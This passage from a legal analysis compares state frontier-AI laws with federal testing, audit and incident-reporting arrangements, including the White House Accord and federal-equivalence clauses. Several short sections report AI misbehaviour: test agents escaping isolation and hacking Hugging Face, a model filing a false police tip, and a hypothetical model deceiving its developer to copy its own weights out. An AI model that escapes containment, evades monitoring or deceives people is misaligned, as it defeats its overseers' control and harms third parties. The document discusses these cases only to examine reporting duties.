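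The episode makes the June framework look less voluntary than its text suggests. The ban on mandatory licensing limits only the order's own section on frontier models, and another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. A developer that declines early testing breaks no rule, but it may then learn of the government's objections through an order issued after launch. CAISI's reviewers also work for the department that issues export licenses, so companies have an obvious reason to keep it satisfied.

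The episode showed that the government can bind one company very quickly if it has, or claims, statutory power. But it did not create a testing standard that other developers could read and follow, and the withdrawal left the legal doubts unresolved.

### The White House Accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. The White House then turned to public promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

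The Accord is about a page long and calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently, and a committee of independent board members should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

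At first the Accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Due | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
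| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

Each company can apparently write its own "minimum standards", which are due in January and are not federal standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as calling them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". However, the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices.

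The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards in place. The auditors may at first have little to audit against. Hiring an auditor is also a much smaller commitment than completing an audit, and Stan notes that the companies have no deadline for completing one.

The Accord imposes no penalty on a company that misses a deadline, though the company faces embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House. The president called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

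The Accord therefore ranks near the bottom in legal force, beside NIST's guidance. In practice it is more demanding than the guidance, which is addressed to everyone, because it has named signatories and dates. Journalists and members of Congress can easily ask which companies have hired an auditor.

### How voluntary standards gain force

A voluntary standard can later become binding, most directly through a contract. The federal government buys a great deal of software and can refuse to buy from companies that do not meet its terms.

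Cybersecurity provides the clearest precedent. NIST wrote a set of security controls, Special Publication 800-171, for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. NIST cannot enforce these controls, but the Defense Department put them into its contracts, so a contractor that lies about compliance can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such allegations. It had reported a security score of 104, near the maximum of 110, and left that score on file for months after an outside consultant put the true figure at minus 142.

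The government could do the same with AI testing. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The government could make a CAISI evaluation a condition of such work. The companies want to keep federal contracts flowing and offered ideas for doing so during August talks over secret safety measures, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

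Contracts can also carry requirements that have little to do with safety. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to make vendors that break the contract's terms pay for removing the model. Procurement requirements affect only companies that want federal business, but most of the largest developers do.

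Negligence law can give a standard force even over a company that never agreed to follow it. A plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges and juries can consider published standards and other companies' practices when deciding what was reasonable. Ignoring voluntary guidance is only evidence of a lack of reasonable care, whereas violating a safety statute can prove it by itself in many states.

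Following common practice is not a complete defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats missed storm warnings because they had no working radios and lost their coal barges. No law required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them. The federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that did not run a test that NIST recommended and its competitors ran. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the harm, which could be very hard if a criminal had misused the model. The NSA's classified benchmark is far less useful to a plaintiff, because a court can hardly blame a company for falling short of a standard that the company, its competitors and the jury have never seen.

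The Accord could also affect lawsuits. If an outside auditor warned a company about a weak control and the board did nothing, the auditor's report might be the best evidence against the company. This risk encourages boards to act on such reports, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to limit the audit's scope.

Public promises can create liability of their own, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, including by breaking promises about their products. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order. When the FTC later accused Facebook of violating that order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

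A developer that advertised its compliance with the Accord but had no working controls might face a similar case, if the claim mattered to customers. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The agency would therefore know what the companies had promised, but its chairman might be reluctant to challenge an arrangement the president regards as an achievement.

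Lawmakers can also refer to a voluntary standard in a statute. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, and in 2018 Ohio gave businesses that follow it or certain other standards a legal defense against lawsuits over data breaches. The state frontier laws take a similar approach in their clauses on federal incident-reporting standards. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. If Congress did so, the measures could bind developers and displace state law.

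## Where the requirements overlap, repeat or conflict

A frontier developer faces three state laws and may also agree to several federal arrangements on the same subjects. Two rules on the same subject can relate in four ways. Not all of these are duplication, and some cause a company no trouble.

Two rules overlap if they address the same subject. For example, the states' frameworks and the NSA's classified benchmark both concern a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Overlap does not necessarily create extra work, because one of the rules may be only advisory.

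Duplication means that two authorities require the same act, and registration is the clearest example. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must give New York and Illinois nearly the same statement of its names, owners and contacts, and filing in one state does not count in the other. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the other two laws each provide that their duties apply in addition to those under any other law.

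Two rules diverge when they require different acts but a company can do both. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

Two rules conflict, in the practical sense used here, when a company cannot obey both. No state duty that applies now or from January conflicts with any published federal requirement for frontier models. The closest case is Illinois's audit rule, which from 2028 could require a company to show classified test results to an auditor.

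A company that has not agreed to any voluntary federal testing arrangement faces overlap between the state and federal layers, but no duplication, divergence or conflict.

### The two layers, duty by duty

The table assumes a company that has signed a CAISI agreement and the White House Accord and takes part in the June framework.

| Duty | State laws | Federal arrangements | Relation | Could one document or test serve both? |
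|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Publish a framework and follow it | NIST guidance; minimum internal standards under the Accord | Divergence | Yes |
| Pre-release testing | Assess the model as the company's own framework provides | CAISI and NSA tests | Divergence | Partly |
| Publication of results | Publish summaries | CAISI publishes some results; the NSA's benchmark is classified | Divergence, with a risk of conflict | Only where the government allows publication |
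| Incident reporting | Report to each state | No published duty specific to AI | No federal counterpart | There is no federal report to reuse |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Accord signatories must engage an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Divergence | One auditor could do both, with two sets of questions |
| Security of weights | Describe security practices in the framework and follow them | NIST's draft advice | Overlap | Yes |

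The framework is the easiest document to reuse across jurisdictions. The state laws require it to explain how the company uses national standards, so the company can include its work on NIST guidance. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy the other two states.

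However, a large developer that copies its Accord standards into its state framework turns a voluntary promise into one that state attorneys general can enforce with fines. So its lawyers may well prefer two separate documents, even if its engineers would rather maintain one.

A developer can use a CAISI evaluation as one of its own assessments under state law, because the states let companies choose their tests. But a developer that relied only on the NSA's cyber benchmark would have nothing to report on biological weapons or loss of control, which the state laws also cover.

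A developer can send a model to CAISI for government testing without first publishing a transparency report, because the state laws don't count this as deployment. Under the California text in AGORA, a company does not "deploy" a model when it gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it. New York and Illinois have the same exclusion.

A bank that receives a model early as one of the "trusted partners" in the June executive order would be using it to strengthen its defenses, probably not mainly to evaluate it. If a company gave the model to banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the state transparency report would therefore probably be due by 1 March. The company would then have to announce the model, with its release date and intended uses, a month before the public launch. It could redact details that would endanger security, but the laws have no exception for a limited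 release.

The overlap will probably grow. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the states' compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of models covered by the federal process could grow much more slowly, because the NSA's director chooses them.

Accord signatories must engage an outside auditor a year before Illinois's audit duty starts, and they could save trouble by choosing a firm that Illinois would accept. Illinois requires the auditor to be financially independent and to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The same firm could then do both audits, but it would have to assess the company's controls for the Accord and, separately, its compliance with the framework section for Illinois.

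Annual compliance audits could have been a real duplication. New York's original RAISE Act also required one, but the 2026 amendment dropped it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Securing model weights causes the least difficulty. The state laws require a company to describe its security practices and follow them. None sets a technical standard that might conflict with NIST's advice, so a company can use one security program to comply with the state laws and follow that advice.

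Companies can also accommodate most differences among the states easily. A company can use Illinois's machine-readable format for its risk summaries in every state. One anonymous reporting channel can serve employees in California, Illinois and Connecticut. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that Connecticut's recent AI law adopts comparable whistleblower protections with the same compute and revenue thresholds, and requires the channel by 1 January 2027.

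Crowell & Moring and Cooley both conclude that a single compliance program is feasible, though Cooley cautions that New York may add differences through its rulemaking power.

### A theft of model weights on 4 January 2027

Suppose a large frontier developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, 4 January 2027, that someone has stolen the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt yet.

A company whose model weights are stolen does not have to file a state incident report unless the theft has led to death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and a theft that has injured nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. A California court might read the law more broadly, since the act tells courts to construe it liberally. A cautious company would report the theft to the FBI in any case.

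There is an exception if a model uses deception to evade its developer's monitoring and copies its own weights to an outside server. This could fall under the deception category, which does not require an injury, though the deception would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even without an incident report, the theft could visibly change what the company tells the public. If the company materially changes the security section of its framework in response, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could not safely keep advertising the model's security as it did before the theft.

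Now suppose the developer also learns that morning that the thieves have used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient has died. The state deadlines begin because the theft has now resulted in a death.

| Recipient | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate authority, such as the police | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Tuesday 5 January, 9 a.m. |
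| New York's DIGIT office | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency agency | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois Attorney General | The same | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident | Tuesday 19 January |

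That makes four ordinary reports, plus an urgent disclosure if the thieves might strike again. A single phone call to the FBI might satisfy the urgent disclosure requirement in all three laws, because they describe the recipient in the same words and the FBI is a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over computer crime. Illinois could also combine its two reports into one submission, because its emergency agency must consult the Attorney General when it sets up the reporting system.

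The reports call for the same four facts:

- the date of the incident;
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

The only difference in content is that Illinois's reporting duty lists just the first three facts, although the state must ask for the fourth through its reporting system. Since the definitions of an incident are identical, the company can copy its explanation of why this one qualifies. It could write one page on Wednesday and send it to all four offices. California already accepts reports through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

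If the attack on the hospital came later and the patient died in March, the state deadlines would start running only when the developer learned enough to connect the death with its stolen model. It might never find out, because it cannot monitor a copy that runs on somebody else's computers.

States could at least share the safety reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help Illinois officials see what companies have told New York, but it would not by itself excuse a company from filing in both states.

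No published federal AI arrangement requires a company to report the theft. CAISI agreements or the unpublished June framework may contain notice clauses, so a participating company would have to check its own terms.

General rules on cybersecurity may still apply. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. If the developer were listed and decided this on 4 January, the disclosure would be due on Friday 8 January. The developer may also have to report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, depending on the agency's regulations under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure.

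The securities rule does not depend on an injury, so a listed developer might have to tell its investors about a theft that it did not have to report to any of the three states' AI offices.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Much falls outside the state definitions. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

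It is unclear whether Haiku 4.5 is a frontier model in the legal sense. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the model, which belongs to its line of smaller, cheaper models. New York's original act would also have covered some distilled models, but Cooley notes that the amendment removed that provision. A small model is now covered only if its own training crossed the compute threshold.

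Even if the model qualified, the harm would be too small. Nobody accessed or stole the model's weights, and one tip in a spam folder is far less harmful than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic may have lost control of the model for a moment, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining category, deception, concerns deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and the false tip could at most have deceived the police. The tip also did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The event was therefore not a critical safety incident under any of the three definitions, regardless of the model's training compute.

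Only California's law was in force at the time, and it gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A company that takes two months to notice a qualifying incident can still report it on time. The reporting rules therefore do little to make a company look for incidents, although its framework may commit it to monitoring.

OpenAI had a much closer case the same month. It was testing the cyber capabilities of a group of AI agents, most of them running an internal research model, and had turned off the safeguards that would normally block dangerous activity. Narayan recounts that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to get onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

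An unreleased model can count as a frontier model, because the definition depends on training. The loss-of-control category would still require an injury. The deception category might apply. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" might not cover agents that escaped their isolation. But a regulator would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI owed California a report.

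The Philadelphia case is easy to exclude from reporting, perhaps rightly, since a state emergency office has little use for a report of every spam message. The Hugging Face case is more troubling because agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, and whether anyone had to inform the state may depend on the meaning of "deceptive techniques".

### Publishing assessments when federal results are secret

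The state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The federal government may want its own findings about the same model kept secret. A company can usually satisfy both, but how it does so depends on why the findings are secret and where the company uses them.

The publication duty covers assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to a CAISI test before every release, it has to summarize the result in its transparency report. If the framework does not mention federal tests and the developer runs its own assessments, the developer has a good argument that the duty does not cover the federal findings. This gives developers an incentive to leave the most independent tests out of their frameworks.

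When secret findings belong in a report, the company can usually redact them. Classified results easily qualify for redaction on grounds of national security and compliance with federal law, because disclosing them without authorization can be a federal crime. If the existence of a test is classified, the company does not have to reveal it when explaining the redaction.

Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a particular kind of power-grid equipment. The public report could say that the company removed cyber results for national security reasons, and still summarize the biological tests. Readers would learn that a cyber assessment existed, but not the results.

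Redaction should not leave readers with a false impression. A company that knew of an alarming classified result but published only its own reassuring cyber test might be making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It would be safer for the company to describe its test as incomplete, or to make no claim about the model's cyber risk.

Findings that are confidential but unclassified raise a different problem. A CAISI agreement might require a company to get the government's permission before publishing a result. A contractual promise is not one of the grounds for redaction, so the company would need another reason to redact the result, such as an unpatched security flaw. It might not have such a reason if the model had performed well.

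California is more accommodating here because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. Even if a CAISI agreement counts as such a contract, the word "strictly" suggests that the exception would not help a company that could meet both obligations by redacting a few lines.

The New York and Illinois laws have no such exception. A developer can avoid the problem if its testing agreement allows any disclosure that state law requires, and it should ask for this term before signing.

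The redaction rules also apply only to documents that a developer publishes, so they don't cover the internal-use risk summaries that a large developer sends directly to state offices. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, but the exemption does not entitle state employees to read classified information. Developers should usually be able to leave the classified material out, because the laws require only a summary.

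The Illinois audit will be harder to handle. The company can control how the auditor reads its unredacted documents, but the law does not let it refuse access on the grounds that the auditor has no security clearance.

If a company's unredacted transparency report included a classified NSA test result, showing the report to an auditor without a security clearance would break federal secrecy rules, but withholding it would violate Illinois's access requirement. Using an auditor with a clearance might not solve the problem, because access to classified information also requires a need to know, and the federal government would have to agree that a state audit qualified.

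This would be a real conflict, but a company can prevent it by keeping all classified results out of its state documents. It could run its own unclassified cyber tests for the transparency report and give the auditor those results. It would then test the same capability twice, once for the states and once for the NSA, even though no law requires the duplication.

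## State clauses that accept compliance with a federal standard

A state can reduce duplication by accepting a federal report in place of the one it requires. The California, New York and Illinois laws each contain a federal-equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal standard that state officials have approved. Cooley calls this "federal reciprocity", while the Illinois act uses the term "interoperability".

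These clauses leave the state law in force, so they are not preemption. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it has broken state law. The clauses have had no practical effect so far because no federal standard seems to qualify.

### How California's clause works

California's clause is in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, which deals mainly with reports of critical safety incidents. According to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack, it works in five steps:

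1. The state's Office of Emergency Services "may adopt regulations designating" a federal document, which can be a statute, a regulation or mere guidance.
2. A developer that wants to rely on that document "shall declare its intent" to the office.
3. The developer then counts as "deemed in compliance with this section" to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If it fails to meet the federal standard, the failure "shall constitute a violation of this chapter".
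5. The office "shall revoke" the designation if the federal document no longer meets the state's conditions.

The main condition is that the federal document contains incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

The federal document does not have to require a report to California, so a developer could report an incident to the federal government but not to the state office. Because the office bases its annual summary on the incidents it has reviewed, the summary would omit this one unless federal officials passed the report on.

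The clause can also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Suppose NIST published guidance on reporting AI incidents and California designated it. NIST could not punish anyone for ignoring the guidance. But if a large developer declared that it would rely on the guidance and then failed to report an incident, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

This can happen only to a developer that chooses to make a declaration. Otherwise, the guidance stays voluntary and the developer reports to California as usual. The clause is still stricter than Ohio's data-breach law, which does not penalize companies for ignoring federal guidance.

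Lawyers will probably be wary of such a declaration if the guidance is vague. Much federal guidance recommends that companies "consider" or "address" something. That wording is harmless in a voluntary document, but once a state can sue over it, companies will find it hard to be sure they have complied. A short federal text with a fixed deadline and a clear list of reportable events would be much easier to rely on.

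It is also unclear whether every failure to follow the federal document could lead to a fine. For example, the penalty section in the New York State Senate's text covers a failure to report an incident but does not mention other breaches of a designated standard. If federal guidance also told developers to preserve their computer logs after an incident, a developer that deleted them would violate New York's act but might not face a civil penalty.

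### How the three clauses differ

New York borrowed California's clause and made one useful addition. Illinois changed it much more.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state office does | "may adopt regulations designating" a federal standard | "may adopt regulations designating" a federal standard | "shall designate on its website" a process and one or more federal standards |
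| What the federal standard must contain | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, measures against catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| What the developer is "deemed in compliance with" | "this section" | "subdivision three of this section" | "this Act" |
| Must the developer send the state its federal reports? | No | Yes | No |
| What happens if equivalence ends | The office "shall revoke" the regulation | The office "shall revoke" the regulation | The agency "shall issue updated guidance documents" |

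In New York, a developer that relies on a federal standard must send the state office copies of its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. The developer can therefore use the same report for both governments. This saves less work than California's approach, but it keeps New York officials informed about incidents.

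The copying requirement could create a conflict if a federal standard called for classified reports, because the developer could not lawfully send them to state employees without federal permission. The developer could avoid the conflict by not relying on that standard.

New York's clause also covers only the incident reports themselves. If the state office used its rulemaking power under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law) to require more information after an incident, a developer that had switched to a federal standard would probably still have to give New York that information.

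Illinois's clause is potentially much broader, because it refers to compliance with the whole act. A federal standard could replace the state's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and audits as well as incident reports. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as covering only the state requirements that correspond to federal ones. On that reading, a developer would still have to register in Illinois, pay the state's fee and protect whistleblowers, unless the federal standard also covered those subjects.

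Illinois's conditions are harder to meet. The federal document must address catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". It must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

That last condition is slightly odd, because the audit that Illinois requires does not cover incident reporting. A federal program that copied the Illinois audit might therefore fail to qualify. A sensible official would probably overlook the mismatch, but a cautious one could cite the text as a reason to refuse to accept the program.

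The word "requires" in Illinois's clause may also exclude most voluntary guidance. California and New York accept a document that "states" standards for reporting, which a voluntary document can do. Illinois accepts only a document that "requires the large frontier developer to undergo" audits. NIST could write that a company must have an audit before it claims to follow the guidance, but it is doubtful whether this would satisfy the clause.

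As written, the Illinois clause gives officials less discretion than the California and New York clauses do. The offices in those two states can decline to designate a federal standard even if it meets every condition, but the Illinois agency "shall designate" one or more after consulting the Attorney General. The Illinois clause sets no deadline, however, and the agency cannot comply until a qualifying standard exists.

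The three states also differ in how quickly they could respond if a federal agency weakened its standard. In California and New York, developers could keep relying on the standard until the state office revoked its regulation, which might take months. Illinois could remove the standard from the list on its website much faster. The Illinois clause does not expressly say that removal ends a developer's reliance, but a removed document is presumably no longer "designated".

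### What could qualify today

After New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, the law firm Davis Polk wrote that no federal incident-reporting standard of the required kind existed yet. Nothing published since seems to have changed this.

CAISI's testing program is the most obvious federal candidate because it deals with dangerous capabilities in the same models. Its purpose is suitable, but it does not meet the other conditions. The program is based on agreements with individual companies, which are not laws, regulations or guidance documents. It also has no published rule on reporting incidents, so even a developer that gave CAISI every model it builds would have nothing to substitute for a California incident report.

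The Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule for listed companies is a regulation and requires prompt reports, but its purpose is to inform investors. It would also miss some incidents that the states want reported, such as a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way that has no material effect on the company's finances, so a state could not easily call the rule substantially equivalent.

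The White House Accord is a set of promises by companies. The framework under the June executive order is still secret, so a state office cannot publish it and could hardly tell developers to follow it.

None of the three states appears to have designated a federal standard by early December 2026. California has had the power to do so since January. In May, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directed developers to the state's own reporting portal and mentioned no federal alternative. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

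### A federal guideline with a 10-day deadline

Suppose CAISI publishes a voluntary guideline in which it asks developers to report critical safety incidents to it within 10 days of discovery. The guideline uses the states' definition of an incident, is intended to reduce catastrophic risk, and keeps the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. It does not cover audits.

In the earlier example, a developer learns on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027 that thieves have used its stolen model in an attack that killed a hospital patient.

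| | Deadline under state law | Deadline under the guideline | Would the guideline qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 19 January | 14 January | Probably |
| New York | 7 January | 14 January | Probably not |
| Illinois | 7 January | 14 January | No |

The guideline is stricter than California's 15-day rule, so the state's Office of Emergency Services could designate it. The developer could then declare its reliance on the guideline and report only to CAISI.

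But the developer would also be bound by the shorter deadline. If it reported to CAISI on 16 January, it would be two days late under the guideline and would have violated California law, even though California's ordinary deadline was still three days away. The developer might try to avoid this deadline by withdrawing its declaration on 13 January and reporting to the state instead. The clause sets no notice period for withdrawal, so the office would be wise to set one in its regulation.

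New York would have trouble accepting the guideline, because 10 days is more than three times as long as 72 hours. "Substantially equivalent" allows a small difference, perhaps a four-day deadline, but probably not an extra week after a death.

A developer could reply that the state should compare the standards as a whole. If CAISI's guideline also covered thefts of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone, it would be slower than New York's law but would reveal more incidents. The act does not specify whether each part of the federal standard must match or a strength in one part can offset a weakness in another, so officials applying the same words could reasonably reach different answers.

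In Illinois, the guideline would fail for the same reason and because it does not require audits. Shortening the deadline to 72 hours would probably make the guideline acceptable in New York but not in Illinois.

The developer would therefore gain very little. It would still have to report to New York and Illinois by 7 January, and could easily send California the same page. Relying on the guideline would replace its California filing with one to CAISI. Equivalence reduces the number of filings only if a developer already has to report to a federal agency or would choose to do so anyway.

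### SB 3444 and agreements with federal agencies

Illinois legislators also had a much looser clause before them in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill mainly sought to protect developers from liability if their models caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol before releasing the model, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

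A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead be "deemed to have complied" by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models for research, support evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about models that were already public. The developer could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union safety requirements.

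A CAISI testing agreement might well have met these conditions, depending on its terms. The developer would only have had to certify to the Attorney General that it had signed a qualifying agreement. No state official would have had to decide whether the federal program was as strict as Illinois's rules.

The bill did not require the model to do well in the federal tests, or the developer to fix what the testers found. A company could have signed the agreement, received an alarming result, released the model and still claimed the protection, provided its conduct was not reckless. Even the recklessness condition was not clearly preserved, because the bill deemed the developer to have complied with the whole subsection containing it. A court would probably have applied that provision only to the publication duties.

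SB 3444 would also have stopped applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. Rules can overlap without being equivalent, so a weak federal rule could have ended both the state's requirements and the act's liability protection. It would be strange for a developer to want this provision unless it expected similar protection from Congress.

OpenAI supported the bill, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). The company said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

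Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a different one. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for weak requirements.

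These critics were attacking the liability shield rather than the federal-agreement clause. But the shield made the clause much more dangerous, because a developer with a federal agreement could have avoided paying the victims of a catastrophe under SB 3444. By comparison, a developer that relies on a federal standard under SB 315 avoids some paperwork.

The bill seems to have stalled in committee, although it may technically remain pending until the two-year legislative session ends. PPC Land reported that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026 and that it reached the Senate's AI and social media committee two weeks later, with a deadline of 24 April. Experts had told Munis that it was unlikely to pass.

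The legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May instead. Cunningham became a co-sponsor that week, according to LegiScan. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill before it passed, as Zimmermann reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026).

### What the clauses can achieve

Federal-equivalence clauses could let a future federal standard satisfy state duties without amendments to the state laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. This is the best argument for the clauses. They also leave the state duties in place if the federal standard disappears. If Congress instead preempted those duties and a later administration stopped enforcing the federal replacement, the states might have no duties of their own to enforce.

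The California and New York clauses can remove little duplication because they cover only incident reports, which are short and should be rare. Illinois's clause could save a company much more work, since an annual audit is a far bigger job than a one-page report, but it is also the hardest to use.

States could still accept a federal standard that is weakly enforced. The clauses direct state officials to compare the federal document's text with state requirements, and don't mention how well a federal agency enforces it. CAISI could copy New York's 72-hour rule word for word and then leave the reports unread. The rule's wording would still look equivalent, and in California the state office might never see the reports either.

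New York's copying requirement protects against this, and California and Illinois would do well to adopt it. A developer can send the second copy in a few minutes, and at least one state office then has the facts if federal officials do nothing.

The need for each state to decide separately is harder to fix. A federal agency that wanted one standard to work in all three states would have to write it to meet Illinois's conditions, which would probably satisfy California and New York too. CAISI could write the incident-reporting part under its existing role. But it cannot require developers to undergo audits, so a standard that satisfied all three states would probably need an act of Congress.

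## Whether existing federal law already overrides the state laws

States' equivalence clauses let them decide whether to accept a federal standard. Preemption can occur without a state's consent but requires a federal law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one on the safety of frontier models. The California, New York and Illinois laws therefore remain almost entirely enforceable. The clearest exception would be a binding federal order that forbade a developer to disclose something a state required it to disclose, though the order would excuse the developer only from that disclosure.

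No federal statute expressly bars these laws. A challenger would have to persuade a court that Congress implicitly overrode them, or rely on parts of the Constitution that limit states even where Congress has not legislated.

### Whether Congress has taken over the field

Field preemption applies when Congress has taken over a subject completely and the state law falls within that subject. Both conditions were met in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Arizona had made it a state crime for noncitizens to fail to carry the registration papers that federal law required. The provision largely repeated the federal rule, but the Supreme Court struck it down because Congress had created a complete registration system with its own penalties.

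The first premise is false because Congress has created nothing comparable for frontier models. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 supports research and directs NIST to develop voluntary standards, which developers can ignore without penalty.

A challenger could argue instead that the federal interest is dominant, since frontier models matter to defense, intelligence and competition with China. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court reviewed Washington State's oil-tanker rules without the usual presumption that federal law leaves state safety laws in place, because the federal government had regulated shipping since the country's earliest days. But Congress had also passed detailed statutes on tankers. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* argues that AI's interstate and security stakes are reasons for Congress to regulate but do not by themselves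 stop the states from doing so.

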